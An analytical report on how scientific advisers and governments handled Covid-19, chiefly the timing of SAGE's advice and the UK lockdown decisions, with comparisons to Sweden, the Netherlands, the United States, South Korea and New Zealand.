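Birch's main criticism of SAGE is that its worst-case scenario was pessimistic about vaccines and compliance but optimistic about how fast the virus would spread. Planners who relied on it were therefore unprepared for a faster epidemic. The 4 March draft assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, although a study in *The Lancet* had estimated 2.7 in January and researchers at Los Alamos had suggested 4.7 to 6.6 in February. SAGE also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

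### Where "behavioural fatigue" came from

In the second week of March, Whitty warned publicly that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Critics attacked this idea under the name "behavioural fatigue". The title of a 2020 BMJ article, cited in the 2024 book *Behavioural Economics and Policy for Pandemics*, described it as flawed and central to the pandemic response.

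SAGE's minutes give little support to the claim that it advised delay because people would tire of restrictions. On 13 March SAGE noted weak evidence that people find quarantine harder the longer it lasts, and no comparable evidence for social distancing. It said this difficulty was no reason to delay measures justified on epidemiological grounds. On 16 March it agreed to base its advice on what the NHS needed and what the modelling suggested, leaving aside the limited evidence on compliance.

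But doubts about whether the public would comply had influenced the advice in other ways. SAGE's planners assumed that 50% of households would comply with quarantine, called that figure high, and warned that it might be unachievable. On 10 March SAGE wanted to balance the theoretical effect of each measure against what people could keep up for long periods. The public then did more than the planners expected. Over the weekend before the lockdown, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs fell by 80% to 90%.

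### Should advisers recommend a policy?

Birch calls advice "normatively light" if it sets out what each option would probably achieve without endorsing one, and "normatively heavy" if it recommends a course of action. Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE gave only the light kind. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) likewise described SAGE's job as advising elected politicians, who made the decisions.

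SAGE sometimes left policy choices to politicians and sometimes endorsed particular policies. In late February it called the choice between strict and gradual measures "a political decision". On 5 March it wrote that "the science supports" household isolation, which sounds like a finding but favours one policy. SPI-M-O was more direct on 16 March, when it agreed that the government should follow a suppression strategy as soon as practical.

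In normal times, Birch prefers "light" advice, which sets out options without recommending one. A recommendation to close schools depends on how much harm to education is worth accepting to protect hospitals, and voters cannot remove a scientist who gets that balance wrong. If ministers then say they followed the science, nobody is accountable for the judgement. In an emergency, he thinks advisers may recommend a policy if they have good grounds to believe it is the best way to avert a terrible outcome, a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it, and the outcome is bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability.

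The first condition is the difficult one. SAGE endorsed the milder strategy on 5 March, and Birch says it lacked good grounds because it had considered too few options. Advisers cannot easily tell at the time that their grounds are weak. On 13 March SAGE unanimously agreed that full suppression was dangerous, and within three days its own modellers were recommending it. Heavy advice can shorten the decision lag, but it also makes a mistaken consensus more dangerous.

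### What did a week's delay cost?

Hallett concluded that the mandatory lockdown should have started a week earlier. Starting it on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She also thought earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

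The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 came from a model by Edward Knock, Ferguson and others, which estimated that deaths in the first wave would have been 48% lower. The Inquiry subtracted the estimated number of deaths from the actual number. In its executive summary, it wrote that modelling had "established" the reduction.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticised this. It said that "established" overstated the certainty of a result that depends on a model's assumptions, and that the summary was misleading about what the model had compared. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the team had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The 23,000 figure therefore applies to a scenario in which voluntary measures started on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March.

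On 9 March SAGE was not asking for general social distancing, and the next day it planned to wait for 100 intensive-care cases. Some of the 23,000 deaths were therefore due to late advice, not to ministers' hesitation after 16 March. The same model would presumably give a smaller figure if only the lockdown were moved earlier.

Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted the point about certainty in his reply, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). He wrote that "established" was too definitive and that the full report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. On the second point, he answered that the published paper had not made clear that it included the voluntary measures. He promised stronger checks on future summaries but said that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses.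 The regulator had not questioned that conclusion. But a consensus that the lockdown was a week late does not show how many deaths an earlier one would have prevented, and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* and other coverage repeated the number.

### The case that lockdown was a mistake

Some critics deny that an earlier lockdown would have been better. An article in UnHerd (2025) complained that Hallett had left out cost-benefit studies by economists who found that the economic, educational and psychological harm far outweighed the benefits. One of the economists, Douglas Allen, expects lockdown to rank among the greatest peacetime policy failures. The critics have a point about the process, because Hallett herself found that governments had not sufficiently examined the wider effects, and SAGE was only beginning to ask for estimates of deaths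 caused by the restrictions on 23 March, the day the lockdown began.

spiked's *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) argues that an earlier lockdown would not have prevented the deaths that followed when hospitals moved older patients into care homes from 17 March. Different hospital practices would certainly have helped more directly. But fewer infections outside would also have meant fewer infected patients to discharge, and fewer infected staff going into the homes.

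Hallett rejected the claim that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then they had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. A scientist who gave evidence to the Inquiry takes a middle position in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*. He accepts that lockdowns did vast damage and thinks governments could have avoided them, but he was surprised to hear so little at the hearings about how they could have done so. Most witnesses discussed the date instead. Hancock thought the lockdown should have come three weeks earlier, which would have been 2 March, the day SPI-M-O reported that the virus was probably spreading in the UK.

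## What sped up and what lagged in the rest of the UK's pandemic advice?

After the first lockdown, drug trials, random testing and genome sequencing gave UK advisers much better evidence much faster. But ministers, who had acted within days of SAGE's formal advice in March 2020, took more than six weeks that autumn to impose a lockdown of the kind SAGE had proposed. Advisers were also slow on some questions, such as how much the virus spread through the air, and their December 2021 scenarios for the Omicron variant turned out too pessimistic.

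### Trials and surveys

RECOVERY, a trial that the University of Oxford ran in NHS hospitals, tested existing drugs on patients with Covid-19. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. The researchers could therefore test several drugs at once against the same comparison group, and could drop a drug that failed and add another without starting a new trial. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, was one of the trial's two leaders.

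The first patient joined the trial on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, 89 days later, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths. Their full report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who did not.

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died within 28 days, with dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
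|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. Doctors could hardly have learned this by giving the drug to everyone and watching what happened.

The NHS approved dexamethasone for Covid-19 within hours of the announcement. Publication took six days, and until then doctors elsewhere had only a summary of the results. The decision was unusually easy because hospitals already stocked the drug and nobody had to weigh lives against jobs or schooling.

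The RECOVERY trial was quick partly because officials had removed obstacles to it. *Chapter 3* of the technical report that the UK's chief medical officers, their deputies and Vallance published in January 2023 describes what they did. A panel that started work in January 2020 chose a limited number of studies to prioritise. Ethical and regulatory reviews often took days instead of months. On 1 April 2020 the chief medical officers asked doctors to enrol patients in the priority trials and to stop prescribing unproven drugs outside them. Some hospitals recruited 60% of eligible patients to RECOVERY even at the peak of the first wave.

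Moving quickly disrupted other medical research, which slowed or stopped and was slow to restart. The approach also worked less well for early-stage drug trials than for large late-stage ones. Vallance and the medical officers are judging their own work here, but they admit these weaknesses, and the dexamethasone result doesn't depend on their opinion.

Surveys fixed much of what had misled SAGE in March. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its infection survey in late April 2020. It swabbed people in randomly chosen households, whether or not they felt ill, to estimate what share of the population had the virus. REACT, a programme led by Imperial College London, began in May and posted swab kits to random samples of more than 100,000 people in England, roughly once a month. From June it also used finger-prick tests to estimate how many people had antibodies from an earlier infection.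 Neither survey depended on who could get a test, so a change in testing policy could not create a false rise or fall in infections.

The COVID-19 Genomics UK consortium (COG-UK), which began work in March 2020, read the genetic code of virus samples from patients. Small copying errors build up as a virus spreads, so scientists can use them to draw its family tree and notice when one branch is growing faster than the others.

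Vallance told the Inquiry that by the autumn he was far more confident that he knew what the virus was doing. According to *Chapter 3*, the UK did best where it was already strong before the pandemic. The trials and surveys fit that pattern, but testing and contact tracing do not. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance* notes that Public Health England had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20 and no standing capacity for large-scale contact tracing. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace.

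### Masks and fresh air

SAGE advised on 21 April 2020 that there was, on balance, enough evidence to recommend cloth masks in enclosed spaces where people could not keep apart. The US public health agency had recommended them 18 days earlier, on 3 April. Ministers in London took until 11 May to recommend face coverings, then made them compulsory on public transport on 15 June and in shops in England on 24 July, 94 days after SAGE's advice.

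The Institute for Government partly blamed the slogan "following the science" for the delay to mask rules, according to The Register's *'Following the science' rhetoric led to delay to UK COVID-19 lockdown* (2020). It thought ministers were using incomplete scientific advice to fill gaps in their own strategy. This explains the delay before April better than the delay afterwards, when ministers had the advice but still moved in small steps.

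Advice on airborne spread is harder to date. The virus can hang in the air of a room in small droplets called aerosols, so keeping two metres apart is not enough and ventilation matters. In May 2020 US investigators reported that one singer at a choir practice in Washington State had probably infected 52 of the 60 others present. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter urging health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The government's autumn slogan was still "Hands, Face, Space", and Hallett dates the addition of "Fresh Air" to March 2021, eight months after the letter.

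Vallance denies that his advisers overlooked airborne transmission. He says that SAGE's environmental group considered surfaces, larger droplets and aerosols from the outset, and worked on ventilation as well as distancing. He thought at first that aerosols contributed least, because viruses that spread that way, such as measles, tend to infect far more people per case. He also says that later variants may have spread through the air more easily than the original virus.

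The comparison with measles is weak, because tuberculosis also spreads through the air and is much less contagious. But if Vallance is right about the environmental group's papers, officials could have told people in 2020 to open windows without first settling which route of transmission mattered most. Part of the delay probably arose in passing advice from the scientists to the people who wrote the slogans. When officials revived SPI-B, the behavioural science group, they removed communications from its remit because they saw this as the government's job. The Inquiry found that this arrangement left SPI-B underused and meant nobody was clearly accountable for advice.

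Ministers also undercut their own message. Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, note that Johnson sat unmasked indoors beside the 95-year-old David Attenborough in November 2021, while the government still recommended masks in crowded, enclosed places. They want chief advisers to correct ministers publicly when this happens. Michie sat on both SPI-B and Independent SAGE, so she had a stake in the argument. Advisers who publicly corrected ministers would probably lose some access to them, but advisers who stay silent can appear to agree.

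### Eat Out to Help Out

In August 2020 the government paid half the price of restaurant customers' food and soft drinks three days a week. Restaurant bookings on those days were up by more than half on the previous August, according to OpenTable figures that the BBC reported. The Treasury feared mass unemployment and developed the plan in May and June, by its own account in *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026). An official at HMRC, the tax authority, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he took charge of the scheme on 25 June, 39 days before it opened.

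Nobody asked SAGE about the Eat Out to Help Out scheme. Vallance and Hancock, the health secretary, both said they learned of it when Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced it on 8 July (The Irish News' *Eat Out to Help Out protected workers from ‘devastating’ job losses* (2023)). The Inquiry found the scheme was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", the BBC reported.

Sunak replied that he had not needed the advisers' input because the scheme was part of a reopening that ministers had already agreed, and the advisers had "ample opportunity" to object after the announcement (Dunton (2023), in *Sunak says expert advice ‘not needed’ for Eat Out to Help Out*). He is partly right. The scheme started 26 days after he announced it, SAGE's scientists could raise matters without being asked, and the scheme is not named in SAGE's minutes. Vallance says he would have repeated the general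 rule that more close contact between households means more infection, and that ministers already knew it.

Agreeing to reopen restaurants was a separate decision from subsidising meals in them. On 23 June SAGE had warned that the government might have to tighten other measures at the end of the summer so that schools could open safely. A subsidy for indoor meals left less room to reopen schools safely, and an adviser could have explained this in an afternoon. Some evidence suggests that the extra visits raised case numbers, but it is unclear how many infections the scheme caused. Vallance accepts that SAGE could not separate the scheme's effect from the effects of relaxing other rules at about the same time.

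### The circuit breaker

By September SAGE had the data it had lacked in March, and it gave its advice early and repeatedly. The table compares that advice with what the government did, based mostly on Vallance's account.

| Date in 2020 | Advisers | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | SAGE compares the situation with early February | |
| 14 September | SAGE has given no specific advice on the new limit | Limits social gatherings to six people |
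| 17 September | SAGE suggests a two-week "circuit breaker" | |
| 21 September | SAGE puts it on a list of five measures to consider at once | |
| 24 September | SAGE says that measures work better the earlier they start | Closes pubs and restaurants at 10pm |
| 9 to 12 October | Whitty and Vallance warn that the strictest local tier is too weak | Announces three tiers of local restrictions |
| 31 October | | Announces a lockdown from 5 November |

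A circuit breaker is a short, planned lockdown. SAGE estimated that two weeks of restrictions like those of late May could delay the epidemic by about four weeks. If infections halved during the two weeks and doubled over the next two, they would be back at their starting level four weeks after the lockdown began. In the meantime, fewer people would be in hospital and there would be few enough cases for contact tracers to cope.

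SAGE's advice lagged only briefly behind the evidence. As late as 10 September, estimates of daily growth ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive, although SAGE expected them to rise. A week later it saw that hospital admissions were doubling every seven to nine days, and it proposed the circuit breaker at the same meeting. England's lockdown began 45 days after the list of 21 September. On 1 October SAGE put the doubling time for infections at 8 to 14 days, and even at the slower rate they would have grown about ninefold in 45 days. They grew more slowly than that because the new rules and people's own caution had some effect.

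Vallance and Whitty gave a televised briefing on 21 September, so ministers could not easily say they had missed the warning. It was the only briefing Vallance remembers doing without a minister. He showed that if 5,000 daily cases doubled every week, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Critics accused him of scaremongering, although he had said the chart was not a prediction. Deaths were averaging 443 a day around 14 November. Vallance also points out that SPI-M-O estimated 43,000 to 74,000 daily infections in England by 15 October. That is a less fair comparison, because the chart extended reported cases and the estimate included people who never took a test.

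The advisers had also become better at explaining their work. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the modellers wrote short guides for officials and drew "ready reckoners", charts that showed roughly how fast the virus would spread with, say, schools open and half the usual contact at work.

Johnson waited to introduce further restrictions. Vallance says that the Treasury opposed them and that backbench MPs pressed Johnson not to introduce them. On 20 September Johnson heard from five scientists. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of Oxford University argued that the virus was no worse than influenza and that the population should become infected, though both suggested that some further measures might be needed. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's chief epidemiologist, said that the government should intervene and that it was a myth that Sweden had done nothing.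 McLean and John Edmunds urged fast and extensive action, and McLean warned that contact tracing would not work well in a large second wave. Vallance noticed that none of the five argued against all further measures.

Johnson was weighing real harms. As Whitty had said at the briefing, unemployment and poverty also damage health. But delay hurt the economy too, since people stay away from shops when infection is high, and it ended in a four-week lockdown anyway. Whitty and Vallance had told the Cabinet Secretary on 9 October that the top tier matched neither of two workable plans. It was too mild to act as a circuit breaker and too short to hold infections down through the winter. Places in the lower tiers also tended to catch up with the others, because they were usually at an earlier stage of the same growth.

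Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to argue for a circuit breaker. The minutes of 21 September came out three weeks later, on the day Johnson announced the tiers. The minutes of 17 September, which first proposed the circuit breaker, came out on 30 October, the day before he announced the lockdown.

It is less certain that a circuit breaker would have prevented the lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that one in late September or early October could have shortened the lockdown or possibly avoided it. Vallance doubts that a single break would have avoided it. SAGE told ministers on 24 September that long-term control would probably need repeated breaks or lasting restrictions afterwards.

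The other UK governments tried versions of the idea, and their experience supports Vallance. Welsh ministers learned on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but did not ask for modelling of a two-week "firebreak" until 11 October, and the firebreak began on 23 October. Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December, according to the Inquiry's summary, which is reproduced on a local blog (Owl, 2025, *Oscillations and mistakes repeated*). The Inquiry blames weak local rules, a late firebreak and a hasty reopening. Northern Ireland's ministers let their restrictions lapse for a week in November, and cases rose by 25%. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

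Hallett's *Module 2 Report* for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the repetition of the spring's failures "inexcusable", because scientists by then understood the virus and governments had ample warning. Her judgement is harsh but fair to the UK government, given how often Whitty and Vallance repeated their advice.

### Alpha

England left its second lockdown on 2 December, just as a more contagious variant was taking over. COG-UK's earliest samples of the variant, later named Alpha, were taken in Kent and London on 20 and 21 September. Nobody could have known its importance then, because a genome does not show how fast a virus spreads. In early December, public health scientists investigating why cases in Kent kept rising under restrictions found that the variant accounted for many of them. By luck, they could track its spread through ordinary test results without waiting for sequencing, because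 one common swab test failed to detect one of its three genetic targets when the sample was Alpha.

Hancock told Parliament about the variant on 14 December. On 18 December NERVTAG concluded with moderate confidence that it spread substantially faster, with a growth rate about 70% higher than that of other variants. The next day Johnson put London and much of the south-east under a new "stay at home" tier and cut back the planned relaxation of rules at Christmas. On 4 January 2021 he announced a third national lockdown.

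Ministers took about a day to respond to the news about Alpha. The Inquiry still criticises all four governments, because a more contagious variant was foreseeable and they kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases grew. SAGE had told ministers on 29 October, 51 days before they changed course, that relaxing the rules over the holidays carried "a significant transmission risk". If they had acted on that warning, they would have relied much less on the variant scientists in December.

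The UK's four governments did better with the Delta variant in 2021, when they all took scientific advice to delay lifting restrictions until more people had been vaccinated.

### The Omicron scenarios

South African scientists reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. On 8 December Johnson announced "Plan B" for England, which included working from home and wider use of masks. Three days later, modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios with roughly 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April 2022 without measures beyond Plan B. A week after that, SPI-M-O summarised modelling in which hospital admissions in England peaked at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day.

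Ministers decided against further restrictions before Christmas. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day around New Year, and deaths stayed below 300 a day. The London modellers' projections of total deaths were closer to the outcome than their projections of daily peaks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counts more than 30,000 deaths with Covid-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022. That count covers a longer period and a larger population than the modellers used, so England's total was probably near the bottom of their range.

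The modellers had mostly assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta. Doctors in South Africa had reported milder illness, but their patients were younger and many had already had Covid, so the reports might not have applied to Britain. On 23 December, about four weeks after the first reports of the variant, the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50% to 70% less likely than those with Delta to need hospital admission. That was fast, but the most alarming scenarios had come out five days earlier.

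Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, the other co-chair of SPI-M-O, why there was no scenario with a milder virus. Medley replied that scenarios are not predictions, and that modellers generally model what officials ask them to. He was logically right, because a scenario shows what follows from its assumptions. Some of those assumptions did not hold, since people cut back on socialising before Christmas and the government sped up booster vaccinations. Vallance had used the same defence for his chart in September 2020, and in that case deaths reached twice the figure he showed.

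But readers do take a range as a guide to what is plausible. A minister who sees "600 to 6,000" will take 600 as the good outcome, and the real figure was less than half that. Including a milder variant would have taken the modellers little extra work, and they did add such scenarios at the end of December.

Medley's second point worries critics more. Michie and colleagues found the same habit in July 2021, when England lifted most of its remaining restrictions. SPI-M-O modelled what might happen after the restrictions were lifted but not what would happen if they stayed, apparently because nobody had asked it to. Including that scenario would have made caution look better, whereas the scenario missing in December would have made it look worse. This suggests that the problem was less a bias towards lockdown than letting the people who asked for the modelling choose which scenarios to compare.

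The good result in December 2021 does not prove that waiting was wise. Officials had repeatedly said that the biggest strategic risk was a variant that escaped immunity. The Inquiry concluded that if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, or the vaccines less effective, the consequences would have been "disastrous".

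## How did scientific advisers in other countries handle the same pandemic?

In early 2020, other governments had access to much of the same research but took scientific advice in different ways. Sweden relied on one expert agency, and the Netherlands on an emergency group of invited specialists. In the United States, a laboratory fault held up testing for weeks, while South Korea had already changed its testing rules after an earlier outbreak. New Zealand locked down early but took too long to relax its restrictions.

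### Sweden's expert agency

Swedish ministers left most decisions about infection control to the Public Health Agency, which is largely autonomous. The agency weighed infection control against other public interests before it advised the government, and its director-general had the final word on its position. The agency preferred recommendations to bans.

Denmark adopted strict measures on 11 March 2020, Norway on 12 March, and Finland a few days later. Sweden limited public gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March. The Swedish Corona Commission (2021), a government-appointed inquiry, found that Sweden's early measures did not stop or even substantially slow the virus.

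Very little of Sweden's delay came from the government taking time to decide. In its final report, the Swedish Corona Commission (2022) noted that the government issued the rules the Public Health Agency asked for almost immediately. The time was lost earlier, because the agency wanted evidence that a measure worked before proposing it. The Commission thought the agency should have acted first and scaled measures back later if they proved unnecessary.

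The same government handled the economy the way the Commission wanted. On 11 March, a day after the agency raised its assessment of the risk of community spread from moderate to very high, ministers announced an emergency budget. They chose speed over precision, and the government used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for pandemic measures in 2020. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because an unnecessary closure restricts people's freedom, while an unnecessary loan facility mostly costs money or goes unused.

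Decisions on testing did take a long time. The agency presented a testing strategy on 17 April, but the national government and the regions that run health care argued about who should pay. They settled the dispute on 11 June, 55 days later, and Sweden reached its April target of 100,000 tests a week only in September. The Swedish Corona Commission called the dispute a "complete failure".

The agency's advice on contact tracing was also late. International experts had recommended since the spring of 2020 that tracers look for everyone a patient had met in the previous 48 hours. The agency kept recommending 24 hours until late February 2021, although it could have changed this without a new law.

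Outside advice might have helped Sweden's Public Health Agency, but it did not appoint an external reference group until 17 April 2020, after it had settled its general approach, and the group met too rarely to make full use of its members. Ministers did not press the agency either. In July they accepted three scenarios covering a whole year, and they did not ask for regular updates until late November. The Swedish Corona Commission concluded that the government had depended too heavily on one agency. Lena Hallengren, the health minister at the time, told The Local that she rejected this finding.

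The Commission still judged Sweden's voluntary approach "fundamentally correct". It thought restaurants, shopping centres and similar places should have been closed temporarily in mid-March 2020, but it doubted that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary.

### The Dutch Outbreak Management Team

The Netherlands first convened an Outbreak Management Team (OMT) in 1995, after reviewing its response to a polio outbreak. RIVM, the national public health institute, explains the procedure in *Reasons to convene an OMT*. The head of its infectious disease centre chairs the team and invites specialists suited to the disease. They talk in confidence, but their written advice becomes public, which should mean they publish much sooner after meeting than SAGE did in early 2020. The advice should describe uncertainty and any disagreement. A committee of senior administrators discusses the advice before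 it goes to the health minister.

During the pandemic, the team and the government often departed from this design. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis* (2022), the OMT expressed its advice with more certainty than its own discussions justified and offered no alternative scenarios. Its chair, Jaap van Dissel, attended nearly every crisis meeting, so the advisers had little distance from the decisions. Ministers also acted on the advice so quickly that administrators could no longer properly check whether it was workable, and weakening this check was part of the reason the Dutch had a short decision lag.

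On 10 March 2020 the Dutch government advised people in Noord-Brabant, the province with the largest known outbreak, to work from home if they could. Two days later it extended the advice to the whole country. Officials had been testing mainly people with links to northern Italy or China, so they had missed much of the spread, as British officials had.

The delay in nursing homes was much longer. From March, reports from abroad suggested that infected older people could have unusual symptoms or none, and Dutch staff saw the same thing that spring. The OMT did not recommend that nursing-home staff wear protective equipment as a precaution until August, after further studies were complete. About half of the 10,000 people who had died of Covid-19 in the Netherlands by September were nursing-home residents.

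The Dutch Safety Board found that the Outbreak Management Team (OMT) had allowed for the shortage of protective equipment in its advice without telling ministers. Ministers therefore could not tell whether staff did not need masks or there were not enough of them. Equipment was too scarce for earlier advice to have protected everyone, but ministers would have had a stronger reason to find more if the OMT had separated the need for masks from the shortage.

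Ministers sometimes left out uncertainty that the advisers had disclosed. According to NL Times, the Safety Board found that the OMT had called the effects of a curfew uncertain, but the cabinet hardly mentioned this when it announced one on 20 January 2021. Ministers planned a three-week curfew but extended it five times, to about three months.

Van Dissel also publicly doubted that compulsory face masks were worthwhile, though he stressed that the choice was political. The Safety Board thought such remarks undermined the government's policy. Michie and colleagues wanted British chief advisers to correct ministers in public, and the Dutch experience suggests that doing so can confuse people about which rules to follow. But advisers who hide their doubts mislead the public.

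According to RIVM's *Initial response to Safety Board report on COVID-19 crisis*, the Dutch Safety Board's second report recommended rules of procedure for the team, and RIVM was already writing them. In its last report, the Board (2023) found that the government kept its original objectives even though the crisis had changed.

Parliament's own inquiry has moved slowly. The Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Corona (2026), a committee of MPs, began work in February 2024. Only one of its six original members remained when it opened public hearings in May 2026 (Dutch News, *Dutch parliament’s coronavirus inquiry starts public hearings*, 2026). Van Dissel testified for the second time on 1 July, according to the transcript from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. The last stage is writing the final report.

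### Rapid letters in the United States

According to Pielke, the United States had no formal system of high-level science advice for the pandemic and relied on political appointees. The White House science office and the health department therefore asked the National Academies for help, and the Academies assembled a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases. The National Academy of Medicine's *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases Provides Rapid Response to Government* describes how the committee sent officials "rapid expert consultations" on single questions, such as social distancing or severe illness in young adults. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultations on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) collects those written between 14 March and 8 April 2020. Academies can evidently work fast when officials ask narrow questions and the experts are already in place.

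One question was whether people could spread the virus just by talking. The committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, replied on 1 April that the studies were not conclusive but were consistent with people releasing the virus into the air through normal breathing. He thus told officials which way the evidence pointed and how strong it was, more than three months before the scientists' open letter on airborne spread and almost a year before the UK government changed its slogan.

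Fineberg's letter did not bind the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC still held that the virus spread mainly through larger droplets, the Pulitzer Center reported, and it still put more emphasis on them that summer. It did recommend cloth masks two days after the letter, but it was also responding to evidence that people without symptoms could infect others. So although the Academies' advice lag on airborne spread was short, the lag at the CDC, which wrote the public guidance, was long.

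### Testing after MERS

South Korea had learned about testing from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. A traveller brought it back from the Middle East, and the outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Officials at first refused to name the hospitals where it was spreading. Afterwards the country changed its laws to make officials release such information and to let regulators authorise new tests quickly in an emergency. It also raised the status of its disease control agency.

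South Korea and the United States confirmed their first Covid-19 cases on the same day and approved their first tests on the same day, but events in the two countries then diverged sharply.

| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Confirms its first case | Confirms its first case |
| 27 January | Officials ask companies to develop tests | |
| 4 February | Approves a company's test | Approves the CDC's test |
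| 12 February | | CDC says that some laboratories have had problems with its kits |
| 29 February | | Regulators let qualified laboratories use their own tests while awaiting approval |

Many state laboratories found that the CDC's kits gave positive results for samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. The faulty kits delayed US testing for most of February because other laboratories needed the regulator's permission to use their own tests, and hardly any had it. By the end of the month South Korea had tested more than 80,000 people and the United States only a few thousand.

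The American testing failure was one of manufacturing and regulation more than of advice, but it left advisers without data. SAGE had a similar problem in March, when its figures were up to a week old. South Korea avoided this mainly because officials had decided years earlier who could make tests and how to approve them, and then asked several companies at once to produce them. It also had an obvious place to test, since a large cluster appeared in the city of Daegu in mid-February, while American officials did not know where the virus was.

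### New Zealand's slow exit

New Zealand locked down on 25 March 2020, when it had about 200 known cases and no deaths, and aimed to eliminate the virus. Ministers relied mainly on health ministry officials and on technical advisory groups, including one on vaccines. The country's main Covid-19 law took effect on 13 May, a day after ministers introduced it, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *What happened*. Sweden did not start work on its equivalent until August 2020, and that law came into force in January 2021.

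New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned examined the country's response in two phases. It published its first report in November 2024 and its second, on decisions between February 2021 and October 2022, in March 2026. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) concluded that the country had done well overall and that elimination had saved many lives, but that the government had not adapted early enough when more contagious variants arrived.

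Advisers sometimes wanted to relax the rules before ministers did. *Government response to Covid19 investigation* (Lynch, 2026) reports a finding that Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, stayed in lockdown and cut off from the rest of the country for longer than officials advised. This was also decision lag, although critics of governments in 2020 usually meant delays in imposing restrictions. Ministers may have had good reasons to wait, but the public could not always judge them because the government sometimes limited people's rights without publishing the advice behind the decision.

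In December 2021 officials prepared a briefing that included the vaccine group's concerns about requiring people under 18 to be fully vaccinated. Ministers did not consider it until January, and the Commission also found that they never received fuller advice. The health ministry disputes this, citing a Cabinet paper from March 2022. Even by the ministry's account, the fuller advice took about three months to reach ministers. The ministry has since promised that ministers will formally acknowledge clinical advice when they receive it, which would show when the advice reached them.

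The government published its response on 29 July 2026. It accepted all 63 recommendations in some form, though only 21 in full. In a future pandemic, it will release key advice on decisions that affect people's rights within five working days. This is firmer than the UK's promise on SAGE's papers, which sets no deadline. However, the five days run from the decision, not the advice, so ministers could delay publication by delaying the decision. Under that rule, the British government could have kept SAGE's proposal for a circuit breaker private while still considering it.

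Politics influenced the response. In the National Party's *Government responses to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), the health minister complains that restrictions lasted longer than needed. His party was in opposition when the previous government imposed them. Public health researchers Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues instead called for swift action on the recommendations in *Covid-19 Inquiry*. The largest commitment, a full review of the Health Act, will not begin until the 2028 financial year at the earliest.

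### Studies across countries

More than a hundred researchers in almost 20 countries joined the Evaluation of Science Advice in a Pandemic Emergency (EScAPE), a project that documents how official and unofficial advisers worked during Covid-19. Pielke, who took part, reports that performance was uneven and that people disagreed about what "science advice" should be. Japan entered the pandemic with a stronger advisory system because of the Fukushima nuclear accident. Italy brought in experts on health, social science and ethics, but nobody combined their work into coherent advice.

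Pielke wants governments to employ career specialists to organise expert advice, much as diplomats have staff to prepare summits. These specialists could keep lists of experts and write clear terms of reference before a crisis. Hallett later proposed something similar for the UK. Pielke's case for preparing early is persuasive, because the work is slow and nobody has time for it once infections are doubling.

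Vallance told the UK inquiry that European science advisers burst out laughing on a call when one of them said his country's leader could not follow exponential curves, because they all recognised the problem. In *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that political leaders need policy advice*, Pielke takes this story as evidence that advisers were offering science lessons when politicians needed a set of options and their likely consequences, including the economic ones. He is right that many countries relied too narrowly on public health expertise. But a leader choosing between acting today and acting next week still needs to know how much the epidemic will grow in between.

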